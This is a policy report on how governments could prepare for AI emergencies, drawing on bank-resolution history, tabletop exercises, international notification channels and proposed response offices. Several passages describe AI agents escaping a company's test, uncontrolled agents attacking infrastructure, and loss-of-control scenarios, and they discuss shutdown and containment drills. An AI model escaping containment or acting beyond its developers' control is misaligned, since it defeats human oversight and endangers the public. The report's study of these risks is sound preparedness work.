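On 14 September 2007 Northern Rock announced that it was getting an emergency loan from the Bank of England. Customers queued outside its branches and withdrew £4.6 billion within days. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* calls this the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times. The Treasury stopped the queues on 17 September by promising to guarantee deposits, but it had no good way to end the crisis. Northern Rock closed accounts by hand and would have needed up to 12 weeks to repay its depositors, probably with mistakes in a quarter of cases. Officials also had no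 law that let them nationalise the bank until Parliament passed one in February 2008. The Treasury took it over on the 22nd, 161 days after the loan announcement.

When another lender, Bradford & Bingley, got into trouble that September, the Treasury could act quickly because the law was already in place. Parliament created a permanent system for failing banks in 2009, and the Bank of England used it to sell SVB's British arm to HSBC for £1 on the Monday after the American bank failed.

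Mayes and Wood, in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, conclude that Britain failed in practical implementation, although economic analysis had given the right guidance. The exercises support this conclusion, because officials knew what was missing but nobody had a deadline for supplying it.

### A shutdown plan for an AI developer

A resolution plan could work for AI too. The developer would write a plan for shutting down and containing its most capable model, and a regulator would test it. Suppose that the model runs in ten data centres, that hospitals use it to check prescriptions, and that the company's own research agents run on it. The plan would name the person responsible for each step and set a time limit:

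1. Within 15 minutes, cut the agents' access to outside networks and stop new ones from starting.
2. Within an hour, move the hospitals to an older model or a manual procedure.
3. Within four hours, stop all other use, both by customers and inside the company.
4. Within a day, account for every copy of the weights and save the records that investigators will need.
5. Before any restart, have the cloud providers confirm from their own data that nothing is still running.

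The regulator would first check the plan on paper, then run a drill without warning. It might have the company shut down one data centre and see whether the hospitals' backup works. It could also plant a harmless program that behaves like a runaway agent and time how long staff take to find it. Such a drill at Northern Rock would have exposed the manual account closures long before the run.

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter, so the third limit looks achievable for a public product. The first and fourth would probably be harder to meet, since OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agents.

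If a company failed the drill, the regulator would set a deadline for fixing the problems and could restrict larger training runs until the company passed. The regulator would need legal authority to do that, and separate authority to order a real shutdown. Developers would object that publishing a detailed plan would help attackers, so most of it would have to stay secret. Large banks already divide their resolution plans into a public part and a confidential one.

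### What central banks have and AI authorities lack

In a financial panic people want money, which a central bank can create. Sometimes a promise is enough, as when the Treasury guaranteed money market funds in September 2008. Swagel reports that no further funds failed and that the government made a profit from the fees. In an AI crisis, a promise would not repair a hospital's software. An AI authority might offer computing power or engineers, but it could not create either over a weekend, and neither would recover stolen model weights.

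Central banks also see money moving between banks every day, because banks keep accounts with them. AI authorities mostly see occasional test results and incident reports. UK AISI may know a great deal about a model the week it tests it but very little a month later.

Financial regulators also supervise the firms they may have to rescue, and can demand documents and order changes long before a crisis. This helps explain how the Treasury could gather the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. No AI authority combines such powers with daily data and anything like a central bank's money. The European Commission has some comparable powers over AI developers, but it lacks the data and the money.

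Bank regulators have also had far more practice. The FDIC closed hundreds of banks in the years after 2008. A failed bank stays where it is while officials take it over, but an AI model may already have been copied by the time they act.

### Does a rescue plan encourage recklessness?

People who expect a rescue may take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. While taxpayers supported it, Northern Rock continued to lend up to 125% of a property's value, issuing more than £1.8 billion of these mortgages between September 2007 and February 2008. They made up 30% of its mortgage lending, up from 26% earlier in 2007, though the bank had promised about £1 billion of the money before the crisis.

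AI developers might likewise test dangerous models less carefully if they expected a government team to contain any accident. But letting firms fail as a warning to others can be very expensive, as Lehman's bankruptcy was, and hospitals should not have to suffer for a developer's mistake.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, officials limited moral hazard by protecting only its depositors. Depositors got all their money back, while shareholders and bondholders lost their investments and the FDIC removed the bank's senior managers. Some moral hazard remained, because businesses with very large deposits now have less reason to choose a careful bank.

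An AI developer could cause a disaster and remain rich, so its owners would not automatically lose money. A law would have to make the company pay for the emergency response and the harm, and could require it to replace managers who had ignored the shutdown plan. The law could also set conditions for government help. The National Audit Office found that the Treasury could have sought limits on Northern Rock's riskier lending when it extended its support in October 2007. Similarly, if a developer needed government help to contain a model, the law could make it stop training a more capable one until the regulator had tested the repairs.

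## What have exercises and audits shown?

Most of the AI crisis exercises with public results come from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Its "Day After" exercises deal with crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Ten to sixteen players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. In two hours they hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, discuss it, learn how it has developed, and recommend a response. Note-takers record what the players needed to know, which tools they lacked and which plans they wished they had. RAND researcher Girven said it had run 52 of these sessions by October 2025, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

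| Scenario | Runs and players | Events | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials | A cyber attack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls | Whom to blame and what to shut down |
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; an American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support | Whether to believe the claims, and whether to race or negotiate |
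| Cyber Surprise | 6 runs, with RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials | A Chinese AI system closes the security holes that American spies rely on; cyber attacks then hit the US and Taiwan | Whether to strike back without knowing who attacked |
| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 officials, analysts and specialists | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them |
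| Societal Warfare | 7 runs, with former officials, academics, law students and RAND staff | China exploits anger about AI and jobs, then attacks AI infrastructure | How to respond to a mixture of protest, propaganda and sabotage |

Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise struggled most with finding out who had attacked, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to move against China around Taiwan if it was responsible, but to work with China to lock down networks if AI agents were acting alone. Without knowing who was responsible, they could agree on only a few steps, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

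They also wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but did not know which those were, how to coordinate with their manufacturers, or whether a selective shutdown was possible. Lacking a better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is too broad to show which machines to switch off first.

Players in Cyber Surprise were just as unsure who was behind the attacks, but many favoured aggressive countermeasures. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentator's account of the sessions, describes proposals to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining American access before it disappeared. In the games covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players could not identify the attacker soon enough for the information to be useful. They also worried that state and local officials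 would face the first attacks without clear communication with federal agencies.

The Two Moonshots exercise comes closest to simulating a capability jump. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on how they defined AGI, because the definition affected how much time they thought they had. Those who expected whoever built it first to gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. OpenAI's announcement about Astra in August 2026 was easier to interpret because the company had already published a definition of "Critical".

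*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in that scenario gave the highest priority to disease surveillance and early warning. Both would help whether or not AI had designed the virus. Another 26 games covered slower crises, such as mass unemployment. For these, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends emergency payments that legislators authorise in advance and that start when job losses pass a set level.

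### Senior officials in three European countries

RAND's European branch, UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the players' own government had funded, for large-scale cyber attacks. In the second half, a rival open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer end the crisis.

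*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that players spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold for one. They could not decide which systems to protect first because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed those systems were. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed a company it could not control.

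Players found practical instructions for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning. International negotiations were too slow to help during the simulated crisis. A real government might have slightly longer before a rival model appeared, since open-weight models still trail the most advanced models by some months.

### Exercises by governments and legislators

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on AI scenarios in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios, though it presents its findings as preliminary.

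The American exercises have mostly treated AI as a weapon or a tool. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes one in which members and staff of two House committees faced a simulated crisis over Taiwan, set in 2027. They had to decide which networks to defend first as AI-driven attacks disrupted ports, railways and airports. In April 2026 the US Army invited 14 technology executives to the Pentagon to consider cyber attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* says the event's main purpose was to find AI products that the Army could adopt quickly. Neither these two exercises nor CISA's in 2024 covered what to do about a developer whose new model has become dangerous.

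### How much an exercise can prove

Exercises are good at exposing missing contacts and unclear authority. If senior officials cannot say who may order a model offline, that is a problem however unlikely the scenario. But the designers choose the scenario, so repeating the exercise provides no evidence of how likely it is. An exercise also cannot show that the plan its players ask for would work.

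An exercise's design also affects its findings. RAND left the attacker unknown in Robot Insurgency, so players were bound to conclude that identifying attackers matters. The Hugging Face breach better supports that conclusion, because OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the likely source.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs a game in which one player acts as the AI systems and draws their goals from a range of friendly and hostile ones. One player reported that the humans won easily when the designers assumed a cautious and competent American government that led an international pause, and that the AIs won easily when the cautious and competent government was China's. Two sessions prove little, but they show that the result can depend heavily on which government the designers assume is cautious and competent.

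The number of RAND's games also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. RAND's synthesis of its economic games and its *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* each cover 26 games. Both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, so some games are probably counted twice. An AI tool combined the notes for the economic synthesis before people reviewed them. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 11 of the 17 current or former officials took part in the same run, and analysts filled most seats in the other three.

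Players in a discussion exercise can assume that people will answer their phones and that orders will work. Testing those assumptions requires a larger exercise that includes the organisations that would have to act. Crimson Contagion, for example, included 87 hospitals.

### Choosing what to prepare without a forecast

Exercises produce long lists of things that players would like to have. In their August 2026 paper on capability-based planning, Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to choose among them without estimating which crisis is likeliest. It has five steps:

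1. **Sample the scenarios.** For each type of threat, choose three questions with two possible answers. For cyber attacks, these are whether someone intends the outcome, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three such questions give 2³ = 8 combinations, and planners write a scenario for each. A company's own agents escaping from a test, as in the Hugging Face breach, would be unintended, concentrated and autonomous.
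2. **Define the capabilities.** Each one is a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "deployment", which means stopping people from using a model.
3. **Apply three yes-or-no gates.** Does the scenario create a need for the capability (A)? Could a competent government improvise it in time (D)? Would the response fail without it (N)?
4. **Give coarse scores.** Effectiveness (E) runs from 1, negligible, to 3, enough to change the course of the crisis. Side effects (X) run from 1, money and effort only, to 3, severe or lasting harm. Each scenario also has a severity (S), where 3 means a threat to human existence.
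5. **Apply a decision rule.** Count the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies the rule.

The first step guards against planning from a skewed set of scenarios. American disaster planners once decided which capabilities to build by using 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism, and the resulting list favored capabilities for dealing with terrorism.

The table applies the five rules to an invented case in which criminals are using a public model to attack hospitals around the world, and the government can have the model suspended. We assume that this capability passes gates A and N and scores E = 3 and X = 2, in a scenario with S = 2.

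| Rule | Condition | Does suspension count? |
|---|---|---|
| No regret: helps without severe harm | A, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only: changes the outcome | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm: costs only money and effort | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | No |
| Load-bearing: helps and has no substitute | N, E ≥ 2 | Yes |
| Worst case: the same, in existential scenarios only | N, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | No |

Coordination measures came out ahead under most rules in the pilot, but not under "decisive only". Mobilising institutions satisfied that rule in only one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing deployment satisfied it in nine (32%). Coordination ranks high because it helps a little in almost every scenario, but it rarely ends a crisis by itself. A government that prepared only its committees and contact lists would be following most of the rules but would have no means of stopping a model.

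The results also varied by type of threat. The government needed a capability and could not improvise it in 62% of capability-scenario pairings for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber attacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, but none was indispensable in one scenario about winning a race to AGI. Either the list of capabilities is incomplete or an emergency response cannot solve that kind of problem.

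All these figures are provisional, because the team did the ratings itself and covered only a fifth of the capabilities. A full assessment would cover about 1,800 pairings and have several experts judge each one. Because every scenario counts equally, adding five more about cyber attacks would change the ranking. The method also assumes a generally competent government, so it shows what a state would need rather than what any particular state has, and it doesn't set triggers for action.

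### Britain's official risk assessments

Mengesha and colleagues also examine how the British government plans for risks. Its National Security Risk Assessment, the basis for the public risk register, ranks risks by likelihood and impact. It leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that assessors expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

The likelihood floor is so low that it should exclude few AI risks that anyone takes seriously, and some forecasts put extreme risks well above it. Having to estimate a likelihood at all is the harder problem for officials. The two-year limit matters more than the floor. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years, so a danger that seems too distant to assess may arrive before planners have prepared for it.

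The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a lasting pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than an acute one that could require an emergency response. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this leaves the National Capabilities Assessment as the only current British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led an assessment of all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team challenged the results. But the researchers found no body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require across departments.

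The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It describes five possible worlds, including a "Slow Burn" and a "Take-off", but concentrates on what they would be like rather than on what the state would have to do in them. Mengesha and colleagues judged that each of their crisis scenarios could happen in at least two of the five worlds, though few fitted Slow Burn. Britain has official AI scenarios and an official test of its response capabilities, and could learn a good deal by applying the test to the scenarios.

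### Audits of American readiness

In November 2025, CNAS assessed how ready the United States was to notice new AI dangers, change policy quickly and contain incidents. It judged current arrangements insufficient because a handful of companies held most of the expertise and voluntary information-sharing was already faltering. The White House's AI Action Plan addressed all three areas but did not specify who would carry out parts of it or with what authority. The government has since added the clearinghouse for software flaws, the expert reserve and voluntary practices for AI incidents, so parts of the assessment are out of date. Authority remains unresolved, since no federal statute clearly lets an official pause an unreleased model.

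Unlike a think tank, the Government Accountability Office has a general legal right to see federal records. Its SolarWinds audit found failures, such as missing logs, that outsiders could hardly have discovered. A similar audit of AI planning could check whether agencies have plans, whether those plans are consistent with each other, and whether the officials named in them know about them.

### Missing plans and secret plans

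Governments keep some emergency plans secret, so a plan may exist even if none is public. The evidence for the main gaps varies in strength.

| Claimed gap | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed crisis threshold in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Senior officials had none to use in the exercises | Fairly strong, at the time of the exercises |
| No American plan for AI agents that nobody controls | Players in Robot Insurgency said so in 2025, and about a third were current or former officials | Moderate, and possibly out of date |
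| No British body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require | Mengesha and colleagues found none named | Moderate, since an internal arrangement may exist |
| No American plan for a capability jump | No public document | Weak, since a classified plan may exist |

Officials' actions in a real emergency can be better evidence of their planning than what they publish. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline without an agreed test for bringing it back, so any secret plan either did not cover how to restore the model or went unused. The classified annex to NSPM-11 was not due until September and may have filled that gap. In October the Super Intelligence Force was only starting to build a channel for developers to report breaches and jailbreaks, which suggests that no adequate channel existed, even in secret.

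AI developers, power companies and state governors would all have to act in the first hours, and they cannot follow a secret plan they have not seen. For example, English and Welsh councils did not see the lessons of Exercise Cygnus until the pandemic had arrived. Officials could give each organisation its own part of the plan and keep the rest classified. An auditor with the right clearance could publish whether a plan exists, which office owns it, when officials last rehearsed it and how many faults from that rehearsal remain uncorrected, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

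## How would governments warn and work with one another?

A national plan may do little good if the capability jump happens in another country. Australian ministers cannot order a Californian company to pause a model, and they first heard of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Countries with their own developers may need foreign help too. Agents that escape from an American test could run on rented servers in Finland, and thieves could copy a model's weights to any country with enough chips.

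One government's emergency measures can also alarm another. Suppose the US government learns that an American model can break into power grids. It bars foreigners from using the model, moves the developer's staff to a secure site and gives American power companies early access so they can repair their software. Chinese officials would see a rival restrict a powerful hacking tool and share it only with selected companies, which could look like preparation for an attack. Even allies lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Governments therefore need ways to explain their own actions to each other as well as to warn of danger.

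### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits.

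China published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed on the American term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Neither text defines an incident, which matters more than the difference in wording. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

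Progress since then has been slow. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round of the dialogue in September, and the governments set the second for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report (聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). On 10 November Bessent said the next talks should cover how to test advanced models before release, but he still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

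Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

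Even a well-staffed channel would not help a government that did not know what its own companies were doing. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in a Slovenian newspaper, calls this the more urgent problem on both sides. The United States has no federal reporting law. China's government has far more power over its companies but divides oversight of AI among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best Chinese experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal records.

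The channel also depends on the rest of the US-China relationship. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, under a rule that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had written, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent has the authority to make the channel work, but he is also a party to the dispute most likely to break it. China has refused contact during a dispute before. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined the Pentagon's request for a call.

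The Chinese and US militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). If AI agents broke into a military network, officials would need to know which of the two communication lines to use.

### Other channels

| Channel | Who can contact whom | About what | Known use in an AI emergency |
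|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | The two governments; they have not named the offices | "Incidents", undefined | None |
| International network of AI institutes | Government testing bodies | Test methods and results | None; members have run joint tests |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies report to the OECD, which publishes the answers | How they manage risks | None; not designed for alerts |
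| EU AI Act | The scientific panel can alert the AI Office | A model that may pose a concrete risk across the EU | None |
| UN cyber contact directory | Diplomats and technical staff in more than 100 countries | Serious cyber incidents | None |

The network of institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Staff at the institutes already know one another and have tested models together, so they could compare results quickly. But no member has to warn the others, and national governments can obstruct cooperation. The White House reportedly asked American developers not to give UK AISI access to new models.

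If the EU's scientific panel of independent experts suspects that a general-purpose model is dangerous, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission can then use its investigative powers. This process works inside the EU, but to warn the US or Chinese government, the Commission would have to rely on ordinary diplomacy, or on cybersecurity contacts if the danger was a cyber attack.

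The United Nations opened a contact directory in 2024 so that states could reach the right person in another government during a cyber incident. The directory would suit a warning about AI agents breaking into foreign networks better than one about a model that helps people make biological viruses. The UN also has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but these exist for assessment and discussion.

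### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House, a London think tank, expects these consensus-based bodies to be too slow in an emergency. It proposes that governments write agreements now and keep them ready until a crisis creates the will to sign. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. American officials had a full draft years before other countries were willing to agree.

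An international AI agreement drafted before a crisis would need three features. Governments would first settle its scope, main duties and wording. They would divide the rest into modules, so that they could choose those that fitted the crisis. And they would plan to enforce it through existing institutions, at least at first. The agreement might have a common duty to warn, with separate modules for escaped AI agents, stolen model weights and biological threats. Officials could agree on the text before their governments committed to signing it, leaving the hardest arguments about sovereignty and cost for later.

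Chatham House also wants governments to have contacts that are already in use when a crisis begins, because a prepared draft cannot help in the first hours. Technical experts in different countries would keep exchanging findings, and senior officials would have private back-channels. Allied governments would form rapid-response teams, perhaps through the network of institutes, starting with countries that already share intelligence. These teams could also help allies jointly announce who was behind an attack, as Britain and the EU did with a Russian cyber threat in December 2024.

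The Canadian workshop that CIGI held with the Privy Council Office in March 2025 suggests what the messages would have to achieve. About 30 people, including intelligence officials and AI researchers, considered five possible worlds in 2030. In the mildest, AI has stalled. In another, it is more capable and mostly under its users' control, but society has become vulnerable to it. The other three involve superintelligence:

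- **Hypercompetition:** two or more actors control superintelligent systems, and the danger is a very fast war. Governments would mainly need to reassure each other.
- **Hyperpower:** one actor controls the only such system and could dominate everyone else. It would have little reason to call anybody.
- **Rogue superintelligence:** nobody controls the system. Governments would need each other's help to find and stop it, if that was still possible.

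CIGI recommends that the United States and China start preparing now for future cooperation and, if they refuse, that other countries prepare agreements the two could join later. Countries such as Canada, Japan and Singapore could agree on a form for warnings and practise using it. Until the United States and China joined, though, such an agreement would leave out the governments most likely to have something to warn about.

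### The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to get through. Operators tested the text link every hour. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that they were going only to investigate, which explained an alarming move without revealing anything secret.

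The Soviet navy had ships in the Mediterranean and could watch where the aircraft went. Chinese officials would find it much harder to check why an American developer had suddenly closed a data centre to foreigners. American officials could still explain the closure over an AI hotline, but their Chinese counterparts would have less reason to believe them.

Nuclear accidents offer a closer comparison for warnings. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government said nothing publicly for almost three days, and announced the accident only after Sweden had detected the fallout. Five months later, on 26 September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and another convention on assistance. The notification convention took effect a month after that.

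Negotiators could draft the 1986 conventions on nuclear accident notification and assistance so quickly after Chernobyl because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. This supports the case for writing agreements in advance, since the guidelines helped governments prepare for the next accident. It also shows the limits of doing so, because the guidelines were voluntary and Moscow did not follow them when the reactor exploded.

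The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border. Every member names a contact point reachable at any hour. The convention also lists what the state should report, and most of the items have plausible AI equivalents.

| Nuclear accident | AI agents that have escaped |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When they escaped, which networks they have reached and what they are doing |
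| Cause and likely development | Whether anyone instructed them, and whether they are copying themselves |
| Characteristics of the radioactive release | Signs by which other countries can recognise their activity |
| Weather that could spread it | Cloud accounts and stolen passwords they could use next |
| Protective measures taken or planned | Shutdowns, repairs and restrictions, with the reasons for them |

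A government could fill in the right-hand column without explaining how the model works or handing over its weights, and the recipient would still learn enough to search its own networks. The list works less well for a jump in capability that has not yet caused an incident, because there may be nothing to report except the capability itself.

### Why would a government reveal an advantage?

A government that discovers a decisive capability has good reason to hide it. If an American model found flaws throughout China's military networks, a warning would let China repair them. It might also prompt China to steal the model, start a crash programme or try sabotage. ChinaTechNews reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He would probably also be reluctant to give away a secret lead.

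One option is to require governments to notify each other only about accidents. States accepted the nuclear notification convention adopted after Chernobyl partly because it mostly exempted their weapons programmes. An AI version could cover escaped agents, stolen model weights and attacks that nobody ordered, but not secret research.

A warning often benefits the government that sends it. Foreign officials may be the only people who can switch off the servers where the AI agents are running. They may also retaliate if they mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose a warning does the sender 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrecy, while being blamed for an unexplained attack would do 100. Suppose also that a warning would prevent that blame. If the other side has a probability p of tracing the attack to the sender, silence does 100p units of harm on average, so the warning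 is worth sending whenever p is above 10%.

For escaped agents, p could easily be that high, because victims may notice the break-in themselves, as Hugging Face did. For a secret model that has never left its data centre, p may be close to zero, and a government would lose far more by warning others, because it would give away its advantage. The same calculation therefore gives governments a reason to be honest about accidents but stay silent about secret capabilities.

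Third-party verification would raise the chance of discovery and make true warnings easier to believe. A cloud provider could confirm where the agents had run, and a testing institute from a country both sides trusted could check that a repair worked. But neither government is likely to let foreigners inspect its most secret model. Chatham House suggests that outsiders watch how AI systems behave through their public interfaces, which would not cover a model used only internally. It also mentions chips that report how their owners use them, but nobody makes these at scale.

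A government can deny responsibility for a radioactive release even when other countries detect it. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but no country notified the others under the convention, and Russia denied that the plant was responsible. There is no equivalent of these detectors for an AI model that stays inside a data centre.

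Governments should expect warnings about some accidents and almost none about secret leaps. To prepare for secret leaps, they would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on repairs to hospitals and power grids that help no matter who attacks. A warning will save time only if the recipient's plan sets out what to do next. The World Health Organization's alarm over COVID-19 was less effective because recipients' plans did not do this.

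## Which offices and playbooks have been proposed?

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several bodies that could be responsible for a plan for what officials should do after a warning. The American proposals differ on whether to create a new office, expand CAISI or give the job to the Defense Department. In Australia and China, the main proposals would add AI to existing emergency systems.

### A new emergency unit

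Wasil and colleagues divide emergency preparedness into detecting a threat, escalating it to the right people, and responding. Escalation can fail even when the information is good. A junior official may receive a warning and not know whom to tell, and a senior official may not see why faster AI research is dangerous.

Their proposed AI Emergency Response Unit would combine AI specialists with emergency planners, risk managers and people from national security and defence. The government would also get information in three new ways:

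- regular interviews, for example monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers
- a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, perhaps as part of an existing CISA or FBI tip line
- auditors stationed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

Monthly interviews would provide updates three times as often as the summaries California normally requires. The auditors would attend company meetings and see security information. Because they would work for the government, they would not need the company's permission to call an official, unlike the evaluators Anthropic has invited in.

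The unit would also write short plans for particular scenarios, with triggers, flowcharts and phone numbers. If a company seemed about to lose control of a model, the government would have 48 hours to halt its development, secure the weights and gather experts. The advice on stolen weights is almost all preventive, because nobody can take them back. Officials would try to stop the theft by locking down the data centre, negotiating with the suspected thief or disrupting the hackers. If a model could help people make biological weapons, the government might require the developer to show that the model was safe before releasing its weights for download.

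A unit that only advises and coordinates could not carry out the first of the 48-hour steps, because no US official clearly has the power to halt an unreleased model. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, suggest a narrower measure in which governments, companies and data-centre operators work out in advance how to pause particular AI research workloads. Hospitals could then keep using a model while its developer stopped using it to build the next one. Chan and colleagues also want response plans for several kinds of extreme progress, including ones that cause mass job losses or international instability. They warn that a badly written power could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

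### More work for existing bodies

CNAS would build on CAISI instead, at an estimated cost of $59.2 million a year. That is almost three times the amount in the bill that a House committee approved, but less than 0.5% of private investment in AI in 2024. Pay is one reason for the increase. The 2025 budget request of CAISI's parent agency listed its best-paid AI evaluation job at $164,000, while OpenAI was offering evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares.

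CNAS proposes that CAISI lead on AI risks and that a working group coordinate the other departments. The White House science office and the National Security Council would run the group, which would report regularly to Congress. CNAS also recommends contingency plans for particular scenarios, exercises that include companies, and a permanent process for reviewing incidents.

CNAS expects voluntary cooperation to weaken. A developer that looks hard for dangers and publishes them can seem less safe than a rival that stays silent. One developer reportedly received legal advice not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. CNAS therefore wants officials to prepare a plan for requiring reporting and testing. The Defense Production Act is one possible legal basis, since the government used it for 17 industry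 assessments between 2018 and 2024.

CNAS published its plan in November 2025. Two of its assumptions weakened in 2026, when CAISI lost two directors and the National Security Council had little part in the main AI decisions. The Super Intelligence Force now does some of the coordination, but only temporarily. There is also a tension within the plan, because CAISI depends on developers' goodwill to get their models, and they may share less with it if it also leads the response when something goes wrong.

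Somani and colleagues at RAND recommend measures that do not depend on a new office. Governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments would also track large computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers would write and rehearse procedures for passing on warnings. Most of these measures could start at once, but they do not settle who takes command.

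*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model and to notify a government agency of incidents. The agency would then help change the company's security and safety procedures. In June 2026, officials and Anthropic disagreed over what counted as an adequate repair to Fable 5. A rule like this would at least have established who took part in that decision.

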